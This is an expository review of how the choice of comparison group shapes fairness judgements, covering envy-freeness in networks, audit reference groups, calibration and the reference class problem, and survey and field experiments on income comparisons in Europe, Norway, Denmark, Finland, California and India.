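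Requiring local envy-freeness can greatly reduce the total value of an allocation, even when people make few comparisons. Abebe and colleagues measured this loss by dividing the highest total value that any allocation can produce by the highest total that a locally envy-free one can produce. They proved that in any connected network where seeing is mutual, some set of tastes makes this ratio at least proportional to the square root of the number of people.

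The proof uses a few specialists, each of whom values only one section of the cake, and many generalists who value all of it evenly. With 10,000 people there are 100 specialists, and giving each specialist their favourite section produces a total value of 100. But a generalist next to a specialist will feel envy unless their piece is at least as large, and so will the next generalist along. Every generalist down the chain therefore needs a piece that large, so the specialists' pieces have to be tiny and the total value cannot exceed 5. This is a worst case, and with ordinary tastes, preventing envy may reduce the total value much less.

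*Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian, 2020) models how people in a social network judge whether yes-or-no decisions are fair. In the model, people see a decision as fair if their own outcome is at least as good as the average among their contacts who merited the same outcome. Two equally qualified applicants rejected by a college can therefore disagree about whether they were treated fairly, if one has qualified friends who got in and the other doesn't. Masrour and colleagues warn that an organisation could exploit this. If an office paid every eligible household in Hill and none in Port, and nobody knew anyone in the other district, everyone would see the decisions as fair. Adding friends of friends to each person's comparison group makes such a bias harder to hide.

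### Choosing a reference group for an audit

Auditors usually compare groups rather than individuals, so they must choose one group as the standard. *Aequitas* (2018) describes an auditing toolkit that leaves this choice to the user. The options include the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the metric, and a historically favoured group such as white people.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a grant. Group A has 600 applicants and a success rate of 50%, group B has 300 and a rate of 42%, and group C has 100 and a rate of 60%. The table shows the rates of B and A divided by each of four possible standards.

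| Standard | Rate used as standard | Ratio for group B | Ratio for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-treated group (C) | 60% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Majority group (A) | 50% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| All applicants | 48.6% | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Everyone outside the group | 51.4% for B, 46.5% for A | 0.82 | 1.08 |

An auditor who flags ratios below 0.8, a common legal rule of thumb, would flag group B only when comparing it with the best-treated group. Group A looks slightly disadvantaged by that standard and slightly favoured by the last two. A large group is less likely to be flagged when the standard is the average of all applicants, because its own members make up much of that average. The lowest rate is a sensible standard for harms, such as false accusations, because the group with the lowest rate is the best treated. For a benefit, it would make group B the standard, and no ratio could fall below 1.

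Recent technical work often measures the largest gap between any two groups instead of choosing one reference group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) subtracts the lowest group's figure from the highest group's. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) searches every pair of groups and keeps the sign of each gap to show which group the system favours. In the example, both methods would report a gap of 18 percentage points between C and B. This is a sensible way to look for possible unfairness, but someone still has to decide which groups to include, and removing the small group C would cut the gap to 8 points.

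A few measures use no comparison group. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) includes one that lowers the average predicted risk for a historically disadvantaged group, and another that requires the model's average error in each group to meet a fixed threshold. These resemble the philosophers' noncomparative standards, except that they apply to groups instead of individuals.

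Small groups make the largest gap unreliable. If group C had only 10 members and 6 of them received grants, one fewer grant would lower its rate to 50% and raise group B's ratio from 0.70 to 0.84. Having more small groups makes this worse. If a fair coin decided every application in ten groups of ten people, the highest and lowest success rates would be about 48 percentage points apart on average, although the system treats everyone alike. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected gap would be about 5 points.

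*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) criticises common ways of summarising group gaps for ignoring this kind of statistical bias. It mentions Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, which uses the highest and lowest group results, and LinkedIn's LiFT, which uses indices of economic inequality. Neither reported how uncertain its estimate was.

Jafta and colleagues account for chance by comparing the observed gap with the gaps that a fair system would produce in the same population, which they call the reference distribution. This distribution affects whether the observed gap looks unusual, but not its size. Choosing it requires deciding what a fair system would look like. Even a very unusual gap does not prove discrimination, because it can have other causes.

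The choice of population can affect the result of a fairness audit even when the groups stay the same. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) tested this on census data by changing only how much each record counted towards the population, keeping the records and the model's predictions fixed. Reweighting the records changed how the gaps before and after a model update compared. The paper also cites work by Simson and others in which merging groups, excluding people or testing on a different subset altered fairness scores without changing any predictions.

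### Conditioning and overlapping groups

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that equal success rates take no account of real differences between groups. Conditioning allows for such differences. If z stands for a level of need, the requirement is

P(grant | group A, need = z) = P(grant | group B, need = z) for every z.

Each condition added to a comparison can make it fairer but also makes it less reliable, because fewer people remain in each cell. For example, dividing 1,000 applicants by three groups, five income bands and four household sizes produces 60 cells, with an average of fewer than 17 applicants in each. At that size, chance alone can easily produce large gaps.

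Another approach adjusts for need by comparing each household with itself. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, used records of 3,375 homeless households that had each received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or a place in an emergency shelter. A model had estimated each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system for two years under each of the three services. The gap between a household's best and worst service averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with children.

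With those averages, the same allocation can easily favour either group, depending on the measure. Suppose it delivers 4 of the 7 possible points to households without children and 3 of the 4 to households with children. Households without children have gained more relative to the worst service (4 points against 3) but also lost more relative to the best (3 points against 1). Mashiat and colleagues found this pattern in the real assignments, which favoured households without children by 1.3 points on gains and households with children by 1.6 points on losses. A similar reversal appeared between Black and white men. No allocation can equalise both measures unless the two groups have the same average amount to gain. Gains seem the more natural measure for an agency that aims to help people as much as possible, but an agency that owes each household the service suited to it should look at losses.

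Equal rates across groups can also hide unequal treatment where those groups overlap. Suppose an office pays every woman in Hill, every man in Port and nobody else, and the four combinations of sex and district are equal in size. Half the people in each district and half of each sex are paid, but women in Port and men in Hill receive nothing. According to Masrour and colleagues, Kearns and others named this "fairness gerrymandering", and Kearns's group and other researchers developed methods that check very large collections of subgroups.

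The number of subgroups grows quickly as traits are added. With ten yes-or-no traits, an auditor who can require a yes, require a no or ignore each trait can define 59,049 groups, many of them nearly empty. Checking every possible group won't work either, because some artificial group will always fail, as the paper on causal equal protection observed. Methods that check many subgroups clearly improve on checking sex and race separately, but they still start from a list of traits that somebody considered relevant.

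### Treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness avoids groups by requiring a system to treat similar people similarly. The usual formal version requires |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y, where p(x) is x's chance of a grant and d(x, y) measures how different x and y are. Masrour and colleagues describe d as specific to the task, so a designer has to supply it.

The relief office could set d to the difference in income divided by 100. The Hill household on 80 and the Port household on 140 are then 0.6 apart, so their chances of a grant can differ by as much as 60 percentage points. Or the office could first subtract each district's average income, as in the crude adjustment for location described earlier. Both households are 10 above their district's average, so the distance is 0 and the office must give them the same chance. The choice of d therefore reopens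 the dispute over districts, but less visibly. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* notes that researchers often test even individual fairness methods by measuring gaps between groups.

### Which group's figure applies to a person

Many agencies use scores that predict the chance of an event, such as a household becoming homeless. A score is calibrated within a group if the event happens to members as often as their scores predict, so that it happens to 80% of those with a score of 80%. Formally, P(Y = 1 | s = r, group = d) = r for every score r and every group d on the list, where Y = 1 means that the event happens and s is the score. Many writers say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for people in different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this claim assumes an answer to the reference class problem.

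Hu's main example has eight groups of equal size, covering every combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. Everyone has a score of 8 out of 10. The predicted event happens to 80% of the Black people, 80% of the white people and 80% of each age group, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the event happens to 92.5% of the men and only 67.5% of the women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80% if she is grouped with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if she is grouped with women, and 70% if she is grouped with white women aged 20. An official can't determine from calibration by race which of these figures to use.

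Anyone who says that Emily's score of 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 assumes that race is the right reference class for both of them. Hu thinks this is probably false, since the right class may differ from person to person. Calibrating within every possible group would avoid the assumption, but only a perfect predictor could do it, because the possible groups include one made up of just the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong. If officials had a general method for finding each person's right class, they could look up that class's figure and would not need calibration to interpret a score.

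Hu raises a similar objection to base-rate tracking, a criterion that Benjamin Eva proposed as an alternative. The criterion requires any difference in how a system treats two groups to correspond to a real difference in how often the event happens in them. Hu argues that a group's rate justifies how a system treats a particular loan applicant only if that group is the right reference class for the applicant.

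In Eva's own example of car insurance, young drivers have accidents at a rate of 3.75% whatever their credit record. Old drivers have a rate of 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. The insurer scores everyone with good credit at 5% and everyone with bad credit at 10%. If the credit groups are equal in size, young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, and Eva considers the system fair to both. But an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver with good credit, who is 50% more likely to have an accident. Old drivers with bad credit get a good deal, but that does not help the old driver with good credit.

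Defenders of calibration can reply that they meant only to protect groups. Hu finds that aim much less appealing, because officials make decisions about people, and nobody is an average woman or an average 20-year-old. This objection may be too harsh, since an auditor who learns that scores overstate women's risk on average has found a fault worth fixing, even without knowing Emily's true risk. Hu allows for this use and accepts that calibration may help people look for other kinds of unfairness.

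*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) offers the best reply to the reference class argument. It distinguishes the traditional problem of estimating a single person's probability from that of making predictions for many people at once. For the second problem, it recommends multicalibration, which makes one model consistent with the evidence from many reference classes simultaneously. In outline, a designer chooses a collection of groups, looks for any group in which the scores don't match the outcomes, corrects the scores for those people, and repeats until no large mismatch remains.

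Suppose the designer in Hu's example corrects for sex first, which lowers women's scores from 80% to 67.5%. Among women with that new score, the event happens to 65% of white women and 70% of Black women, so the designer corrects for race, and the score of Emily, who is white, falls to 65%. Among white women with that score, the event happens to 60% of the 35-year-olds and 70% of the 20-year-olds, so a correction for age raises the score of Emily, who is 20, to 70%. Her final score matches the rate for white women aged 20, the narrowest group in the data, although the designer checked only sex, race and age and never listed that group.

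Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate but argues that it helps with the reference class problem only to the extent that it approaches a solution. Multicalibration may be good enough for an agency that has to score thousands of people, since the alternative is usually a score that fits fewer groups. But it does not settle whether Emily's score will still be 70% after the designer adds disability or district to the list of traits. Each new trait makes her group smaller, and with enough of them she will be its only member, leaving no data on anyone else in the group from which to estimate her risk.

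## Surveys of whom people compare themselves with

Fehr and Schmidt called the choice of comparison group an empirical question, but economists have mostly assumed an answer. They pick a group, such as people in the same region or occupation, and test whether the group's income predicts how happy a person is. A few surveys have asked people directly whom they compare themselves with, and in Norway researchers could see whose income people looked up.

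### The groups people name

*Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) uses a wave of the European Social Survey from 2006 and 2007. Interviewers asked about 19,000 people in paid work, in 18 countries, whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own. Work colleagues were the most common group (36%), followed by friends (15%), "others" (7%) and family members (6%). Another 36% said they didn't compare. Among those who named a group, 57% chose colleagues.

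The survey's design may have favoured colleagues, because the question followed others about job satisfaction and work-life balance, and neighbours were not on the list of answers. The share of people who don't compare their incomes is also uncertain. In a separate question, a quarter of respondents said it was "not at all important" to compare their income with other people's, but 27% of them still named a group they compared with.

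People tend to compare themselves with whoever they see most often. Clark and Senik found that comparisons with colleagues are more common among people with longer contracted hours, and comparisons with friends among people who often meet socially. Households that live mainly on government transfers compare less than those that live mainly on wages, and they tend to compare themselves with friends rather than with colleagues, as wage earners do. This difference matters for a benefits agency, but the evidence is limited because the survey put the question only to people with jobs, and many benefit applicants have none.

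People who attach more importance to comparing incomes are less happy. Each one-point increase in importance, on a scale from 0 to 6, is associated with a fall of about 0.09 points in happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10. But unhappy people may compare more because they are looking for an explanation, and a single round of interviews can't show whether the comparing or the unhappiness came first. People who compare themselves with colleagues are slightly happier than those who choose friends, possibly because a colleague's raise is a sign of what they may soon earn themselves, which a friend's raise usually isn't.

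The answers may differ in poorer countries. Clark and Senik cite a survey of Chinese households by Knight and Song, in which two-thirds of respondents said they mainly compared themselves with people in their own village. They also cite Senik's study of 25 formerly communist countries. Well-being suffered most when people's living standard had fallen since before the transition, or when they had done worse than former colleagues or schoolmates. Their general place on the social ladder mattered less.

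### Neighbours' earnings and happiness

People may compare themselves with their neighbours even if they don't say so. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' answers about their well-being to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. The journal version, Luttmer (2005), used repeated face-to-face interviews with 8,944 adults living as couples between 1987 and 1994. Luttmer used the repeated interviews to argue that the result did not come from unhappy people moving to richer areas, or from people in richer areas using the word "happy" differently.

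Luttmer's study did not ask people whom they compared themselves with, and its "neighbours" were everyone in a census area much larger than a street. Perez-Truglia (2019), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, raises a simpler explanation for the results of such studies. Prices tend to be higher where incomes are higher, so the same income buys less among rich neighbours. The household on 110 in Port could be unhappy about its rent without thinking about the household on 180.

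*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used American Gallup survey data to study four ways other people's income could affect well-being: public goods, the cost of living, expectations about one's own future income, and direct effects such as envy or altruism. Well-being was higher where people close by were richer, but lower where people in the wider region were richer. Luttmer's finding is therefore weak evidence that people judge their own share against their neighbours'.

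### Whose income Norwegians looked up

Norwegian tax records are public, and in 2001 newspapers made them searchable online. Perez-Truglia describes a 2007 survey in which about 40% of taxpayers said they had used the search tools. Among users, 61% had looked up close relatives, 42% friends, 26% colleagues, 23% neighbours and 6% politicians. About 77% of users said they searched out of curiosity or for fun, and 2% to monitor others, for example to uncover tax evasion.

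Norwegians most often reported looking up relatives, although only 6% of respondents in the European survey named family. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since Norwegians could report several searches and respondents in the European survey had to pick one group. The Norwegian records also showed net income from all sources, including investments and benefits, so it was hard to tell from them what a colleague was paid. And someone who looks up a sister's income may be curious about it but not use it to judge their own.

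In 2014 the tax agency began to let people see who had looked them up, and searches fell by 88%, presumably because many people had wanted to keep their searches secret from the person concerned. *Public disclosure of tax information* (2022) analysed about one million searches from 2014 and 2015. About a quarter were within households or employment networks that the researchers could identify. Most searchers looked up people similar to themselves, although young people on low incomes also looked up celebrities and older, successful people. The study concludes that social comparison motivated most of the searches. Search records don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but these date from a period when searchers knew they could be seen, so they probably miss many comparisons that people would make only in secret.

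### Which inequalities Danes find unfair

People can compare themselves with a group without thinking the gap between them is unfair. Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, asked about fairness directly. In early 2019 they invited 50,100 people aged 45 to 50, all born in Denmark, through the secure mailbox that Danish authorities use to write to citizens, and they analysed 9,415 completed surveys. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to tax records for the respondents and for everyone in their comparison groups, so the researchers could check whether respondents' beliefs were accurate.

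The survey covered five large groups of people born in the same year as the respondent: the whole birth cohort, and those who shared the respondent's gender, municipality, level of education or sector of work. It also covered three small groups: coworkers at the same workplace, neighbours on the same road or stairwell, and former schoolmates. Respondents guessed their income rank in all eight groups but judged fairness only for the five large ones, on a scale from 1 ("completely fair") to 7 ("completely unfair"), with 4 as neutral.

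| Comparison group (same birth year) | Unfairness score at the middle rank | Fall in score from lowest to highest rank | Rise in score after learning true rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.23 | 1.74 | 0.09 |
| Same gender | 2.36 | 1.83 | 0.07 |
| Same municipality | 2.32 | 1.96 | 0.08 |
| Same education | 2.72 | 2.36 | 0.09 |
| Same sector | 2.77 | 2.47 | 0.08 |

Respondents judged inequality among people with the same education, or in the same sector, about half a point more unfair than inequality in the cohort as a whole, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The difference appears at every income level. But all the averages are on the fair side of the scale, so the typical respondent did not call any of these inequalities unfair. Hvidberg and colleagues often call people in the same sector "co-workers", but most of them will never meet, and the survey did not ask how fair people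 found pay gaps within their own workplace.

Survey respondents gave luck and effort about the same weight in every group. This doesn't support the idea that people blame luck for income gaps that education can't explain, and find those gaps less fair for that reason. The wording may have affected the result, since the survey defined luck as anything outside a person's control, which could include talent. It is still unclear why education and sector stand out.

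By contrast, inequality within their municipality bothered people about as much as inequality in general. The relief office therefore can't cite these Danes' answers as evidence that people care especially about gaps within their own district.

Hvidberg and colleagues also use a simple model to show how the comparison group could affect support for redistribution. A tax at rate τ pays for an equal grant to everybody. If we ignore what a person gains or loses in money and consider only their dislike of having less than others, the rate they want is

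τ = (γ / φ) × (x̄_r − x_i) / x̄

Here x_i is the person's income, x̄_r is the average income in their comparison group, and x̄ is the average in the whole population. The weight γ measures how much they care about the gap, and φ measures how costly taxation is. Suppose γ/φ is 1. If the Hill household with an income of 80 compares itself with all eight households, whose average is 100, it wants a tax of 20%. If it compares itself only with Hill households, whose average is 70, the formula gives −10%, so it wants no tax. The Port household with an income of 110 wants no tax when it compares itself with all eight households and a tax of 20% when it compares itself only with Port households.

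### Misjudged ranks

The respondents knew roughly what a typical person earned. About the median income of their cohort, 45% were within 10% of the correct figure, and 70% reported their own income that accurately. They were worse at judging their own rank. On average, people at the 20th percentile of their sector or workplace thought they were above the 40th, and people at the 20th percentile of their municipality thought they were at around the 30th. Respondents judged their rank among former schoolmates better than their rank among current coworkers.

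High earners, by contrast, ranked themselves too low. Some of this pattern could be mechanical, because people at the very bottom can only guess too high and those at the very top only too low. But random errors of that kind would distort the average guess, not the median, and in the Danish data the median was wrong too. People who knew their own income to within 5% misjudged their rank in much the same way. Hvidberg and colleagues trace the errors to beliefs about other people's incomes, which low earners underestimate and high earners overestimate.

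Respondents also underestimated top incomes among people with their education and in their sector, but were fairly accurate about top incomes in their cohort and municipality. They therefore underestimated inequality most in the two groups where they found it least fair. Limited openness about pay may partly explain this. Managers and people in highly unionised workplaces, who presumably know more about what others earn, were better at ranking themselves among their coworkers.

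People outside Denmark also misjudge their position. Hvidberg and colleagues cite a survey of Buenos Aires households in which only 15% placed themselves in the correct tenth of the income distribution, while 55% guessed too low and 30% too high. If an agency asks applicants whether an award is fair compared with what others in their line of work have, many will base their answers on mistaken beliefs about those people's incomes.

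### Telling people their true rank

Hvidberg and colleagues showed a random half of the respondents their true rank in each of the five large groups before asking about fairness. The other half saw their ranks only after answering. A person's rank is the percentage of the group that has less than they do. A Finnish experiment discussed in the next section also uses this rank information.

People who saw their ranks before answering judged inequality within all five groups more unfair, by 0.07 to 0.09 points. The increase came from people who had overestimated their ranks. Those who had underestimated them did not change their answers significantly. The differences between groups stayed almost the same, so misjudged ranks do not explain why people are more critical of inequality within their education group and sector.

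Because chance decided who saw the ranks first, the information must have caused the increase. Nobody's income had changed, which suggests that people judge inequality partly by how much they benefit from it. A less self-interested explanation is that people who discover that others earn more than they expected may conclude that society is more unequal than it seemed, and object to that.

Unemployment and promotion show the same pattern. Respondents who had been unemployed for at least three months in one of the six years before the survey ranked about 9 places lower in their cohort than otherwise similar people, and they rated inequality within the cohort 0.31 points more unfair. Those who had been promoted to management ranked about 9 places higher. They rated inequality within their cohort 0.19 points less unfair and inequality within their sector 0.42 points less unfair. These are correlations,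 and people who lose their jobs may differ from others in ways that the tax records don't capture.

The study is good evidence about which inequalities bother people more, because it compares each person's answers across groups. If someone tends to give high scores, they do so for every group, so the tendency cancels out. The answers are much weaker evidence about which inequalities are unjust. People might resent a gap within a sector more than a gap between two sectors, even if the first reflects skill and long hours and the second reflects only which industry happens to be profitable.

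Denmark is also one of the most equal countries in the world, and the survey left out immigrants and anyone outside a narrow range of ages. About one in five people invited completed it. The poorer half of the population made up only 29% of the sample, and the top tenth 17%. Hvidberg and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the people they had invited, and their main results held. But reweighting can't show what people in a much poorer country would say. The Chinese households that compared themselves mainly with their own village may well care more about local gaps than these Danes do. An agency that plans to rank households by village would therefore need to ask the people who live there.

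## Experiments that change the comparison people see

Because the Danish researchers showed people their ranks in five groups at once, they couldn't tell which rank had made people more critical of inequality. *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2026) reports a Finnish experiment on relative income that separates the groups. Other researchers have pointed employees to their colleagues' salaries, paid teammates unequally, or let people get used to generous or stingy offers before asking what they would accept.

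### One rank per person

In the summer of 2021, Xu and colleagues invited 20,000 Finns aged 35 to 45 to take an online survey, and 6,642 started it. Each respondent guessed what percentage of people had a lower disposable income than they did in five groups: people born in the same year, adults in the same municipality, people with the same level of education, people in the same occupation, and all adult Finns. An accurate guess could earn them €5. The researchers then randomly assigned what each respondent would see. For each of the five groups, about 800 people saw only their true rank in that group. A control group of 821 saw no rank, and another 1,840 could choose which rank to see.

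Respondents then rated their own income on sliders. One ran from "disappointed" to "pleased", and another from "unfairly low" through "fair" to "unfairly high". Xu and colleagues scored answers on the second slider by their distance from "fair", so calling one's income unfairly high lowered the score as much as calling it unfairly low.

Nine in ten people had underestimated their rank in their municipality and in the country, and the average guess for each was 22 percentage points too low. That is less surprising given that both groups included every adult with an income. Many of those adults are presumably students or pensioners, and someone in mid-career will outrank most of them. When people guessed their rank among those born in the same year, the average guess was only 13 points too low.

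The main result is the coefficient β₃ in this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × (guess − rank) + β₂ × T + β₃ × T × (guess − rank) + controls

Y is a person's answer, measured in standard deviations, and T is 1 for people who saw their rank and 0 for the control group. Guesses and ranks are fractions, so a guess that is 10 percentage points too low counts as −0.1. β₁ measures how strongly errors in people's guesses are associated with their answers among those who saw no rank. β₃ measures how much the effect of seeing the true rank depends on the size of a person's error. If β₃ were zero, seeing the true rank would have the same effect on people who guessed badly as on people who guessed correctly.

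For satisfaction with income in the birth-year group, β₁ is 1.27 and β₃ is −0.83. If two people in the control group have the same true rank but one guesses 10 points lower than the other, the one who guesses lower will be about 0.13 standard deviations less satisfied. Showing both people their true rank reduces that gap by 0.08. β₂, which applies to everyone who sees their rank, raises satisfaction by another 0.025. Someone who had guessed 10 points too low therefore ends up about 0.11 standard deviations more satisfied than without the information.

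The table gives β₃ for each group, with p-values in brackets. Each p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero.

| Group in which people saw their rank | Average guess | β₃, satisfaction with income | β₃, fairness of own income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same birth year | 13 points too low | −0.83 (0.001) | −0.32 (0.20) |
| Same municipality | 22 points too low | −0.74 (0.005) | −0.81 (0.004) |
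| Same education | 20 points too low | −0.99 (below 0.001) | −0.78 (0.001) |
| Same occupation | 13 points too low | −0.66 (0.001) | −0.31 (0.11) |
| All adult Finns | 22 points too low | 0.05 (0.87) | −0.19 (0.51) |

Learning their rank clearly changed how satisfied people were with their income in all four narrow groups but not in the national one. It clearly changed perceived fairness only in the municipality and education groups. In the municipality group, the information removed almost all of the link between wrong guesses and perceived fairness (0.81 out of 0.86).

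There is much weaker evidence than the table suggests that Finns judge the fairness of their income against their neighbours and people with similar schooling, but not against people in the same line of work. A clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another don't establish that the two effects differ. Xu and colleagues tested directly whether the effects differ. If the five true effects were equal, estimates as different as these would turn up about 2% of the time for satisfaction and 6% for fairness. For fairness, the gap between municipality and nation has a p-value of 0.027 by itself, but this rises to 0.27 after correcting for ten such comparisons. The evidence for a gap between municipality and occupation is no stronger.

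In the control group, people who guessed that they ranked low within their occupation also tended to see their income as less fair. This link was at least as strong as the one for municipality (0.94 against 0.86). It doesn't prove that occupation matters, because people who feel badly treated may guess low, but it is a reason to be cautious about the weak result for occupation.

The contrast between municipality and nation is also odd because people's true ranks in the two groups were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96, and so were their average errors. The typical person therefore heard a similar rank, and was about as surprised by it, whichever group they were told about. If the difference in their reactions is real, it must come mostly from how the group was described. Xu and colleagues use this pattern to argue that people who learned one rank did not revise their beliefs about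 the others much. But they didn't ask people to guess their ranks again afterwards, so their results are about the effect of being told a rank, and only indirectly about the rank itself.

Because so many people had underestimated their rank, the information made people see their own incomes as fairer on average. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations in four of the groups, including the national one. Xu and colleagues attribute the national gain to how badly people had underestimated that rank, but their coefficients suggest that correcting an error of 22 points accounts for only about 0.04 of the roughly 0.15 standard deviations. The rest comes from β₂, an effect that applies equally to people who had guessed correctly. The estimates are imprecise, but this effect may have arisen because people liked seeing an official figure that placed them above most of the country.

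Among the people who could choose, 45% asked for their rank within their occupation and fewer than 6% for their national rank. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?*, a companion paper, concludes that most of them wanted information they could use. The tax registers are consistent with that explanation. People who learned that they ranked lower in their occupation than they had thought earned more in 2021 than similar people in the control group, perhaps because they asked for a raise. The effect had faded by 2022. Yet learning the rank that people most wanted to know had no clear effect on how fair they thought their income was. An agency that asks applicants which comparison they would like to see may therefore learn which one they find useful rather than which one they use to judge fairness.

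Learning their national rank did affect how much respondents gave to charity. They could donate up to €15 of their payment. Among those who gave something, the effect of learning the true national rank grew by about €0.35 for every 10 points by which a person had underestimated it. For someone whose guess was 22 points too low, the estimates imply that learning the true rank increased the gift by about €0.50. National comparisons may matter more when people think about what they owe others than when they think about their own pay.

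### Colleagues' salaries

In March 2008 the Sacramento Bee, a Californian newspaper, put the salaries of all state employees in a searchable online database. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, used it for an experiment at three campuses of the University of California. They emailed a random selection of employees asking whether they knew about the site, and surveyed everyone a few days later. Just over 20% replied, and the main analysis covers 6,411 people. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% in the control group to nearly 50%.

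The email reduced satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job. The share of these employees who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. Employees above the median did not become noticeably happier. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this pattern if people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead.

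The average effect was small, a tenth of a standard deviation, but only 28% of recipients visited the site because of the email. If the email affected nobody else, the effect on those who did was about 0.36 standard deviations. They were probably the employees who cared most about relative pay, so the average employee would presumably react less. The satisfaction measure also combines answers about pay, the job as a whole, and whether the employee's pay was fair in relation to others in the department, so the result is good evidence that comparisons upset people but less direct evidence about fairness.

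Card and colleagues could also test Clark and Senik's suggestion that a colleague's high salary gives people hope of earning more themselves. If hope outweighed resentment, the site should have made the lowest-paid employees happier, but it made them less happy.

The employees could look up anyone, so their searches give some evidence of which groups they cared about. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the people who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, 54% looked up people in other departments, and about a quarter looked at other campuses. Card and colleagues also repeated their analysis using the median for the whole campus. For administrative and support staff, the harm to the lower-paid then looked noticeably smaller, which suggests that the department was the better comparison group. For academics, the campus was at least as good a comparison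 group. Low-paid academics became less satisfied, and those above the campus median became more satisfied. A history professor may well compare their pay with an economics professor's, whereas an office assistant probably thinks first of the people sitting nearby.

The pay of superiors has a different effect. In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018) point out that most pay inequality inside organisations is between employees and their bosses. They corrected employees' beliefs about salaries at a large company in Asia. Employees who learned that their peers earned more than they had thought worked less. Those who learned this about their managers worked harder, probably because they hoped to become managers themselves. Card and colleagues couldn't find this hope among peers, but it does seem to exist where employees can be promoted. A pay gap of the same size can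 therefore discourage or encourage people, depending on whether they expect to reach the higher salary.

Norway's searchable tax records were a much larger disclosure. Using surveys from before and after the records went online in 2001, Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Nobody randomised this change, so the result depends on ruling out other changes around the same time. It also combines the effect of poorer Norwegians learning how much other people earned with the effect of other people learning how little poorer Norwegians earned. The Finnish experiment avoided the second effect by telling people their ranks in private. That may partly explain why the Finns' overall satisfaction with life changed so little.

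### Unequal pay in teams of three

In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2016) created pay gaps, whereas giving people information can only reveal gaps that already exist. They hired 378 men in Odisha, India, for one-month jobs in small factories. The men worked in teams of three, and each team in a factory made a different product, such as rope, brooms or incense sticks. Each man made his items alone and received a flat wage for each day he turned up, usually about 250 rupees.

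For the first two weeks everyone earned the same, while staff counted each man's output and ranked the members of each team. Then everyone got a raise of roughly 4%, 8% or 12%. Each team was randomly assigned to one of four pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Least productive | Middle | Most productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 260 | 270 | 280 |
| Equal, low | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Equal, middle | 270 | 270 | 270 |
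| Equal, high | 280 | 280 | 280 |

This design allows a comparison of men with the same wage and rank whose teammates earned different amounts. The least productive man earned 260 rupees under both of the first two schemes. When his teammates earned more than he did, his output was 22% lower, and his attendance fell by 12 percentage points from a base of 94%. Absence explains a little over half of the lost output, and working more slowly seems to explain the rest.

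The better-paid men also missed more work. Attendance was 13 percentage points lower among the middle earners and 10 points lower among the top earners than among men on the same wage in equal teams. They didn't think their own wages were unfair, but they were less likely to say they were happy, and they may have wanted to avoid resentful teammates. Overall, men in unequal teams gave up about 9% of their potential earnings by missing work.

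On the last day, Breza and colleagues paid the teams to build towers, and paid more for taller ones. Unequal teams built 17% shorter towers. The men also solved puzzles in pairs, and those from unequal teams did 28% worse with a teammate than with a stranger. Men on unequal teams seem to have lost some ability to cooperate with each other. They weren't trying to punish their employer, because the factory gained nothing from these games.

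The comparison group in this experiment was essentially a worker's two teammates. Managers kept wages secret, but 74% of the men in teams with unequal pay could correctly report both teammates' wages at the end. Hardly anyone knew what other teams in the same factory earned.

### When workers can see the reason

The damage from unequal pay was concentrated in teams where the reason for it was hard to see. In one of two tests of this, Breza and colleagues compared men by how much less productive they were than the teammate ranked just above them, a gap that varied by chance because teams were formed at random. Where the gap was small, unequal pay reduced output by 0.36 standard deviations and attendance by 17 percentage points. Where it was large, they found no clear effect, but the gap had to be around 20% of output, even though wages differed by less than 5%.

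The second test compared products by how easily workers could see each other's output. Some products pile up beside the worker who makes them, so anyone can see who is fastest. To measure this, Breza and colleagues had asked an earlier set of workers to rank their teammates by output, and the accuracy of their answers varied from almost 0 to 88% depending on the product. For products that those workers had ranked accurately, unequal pay again had no clear effect on output or attendance. The two tests rely on separate random draws, so the shared pattern is more convincing than either result alone.

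The employer paid according to output in every unequal team. Managers had told all the men on the first day that their raise might depend on how much they produced, and had privately told each man his rank within the team a few days before the raise. So a man who made incense sticks more slowly than his teammates had good grounds to infer why he earned less. That apparently wasn't enough unless he could also see the difference in output for himself. This should worry agencies that plan to rely on a written explanation, although experiments on explaining algorithmic decisions test such explanations more directly.

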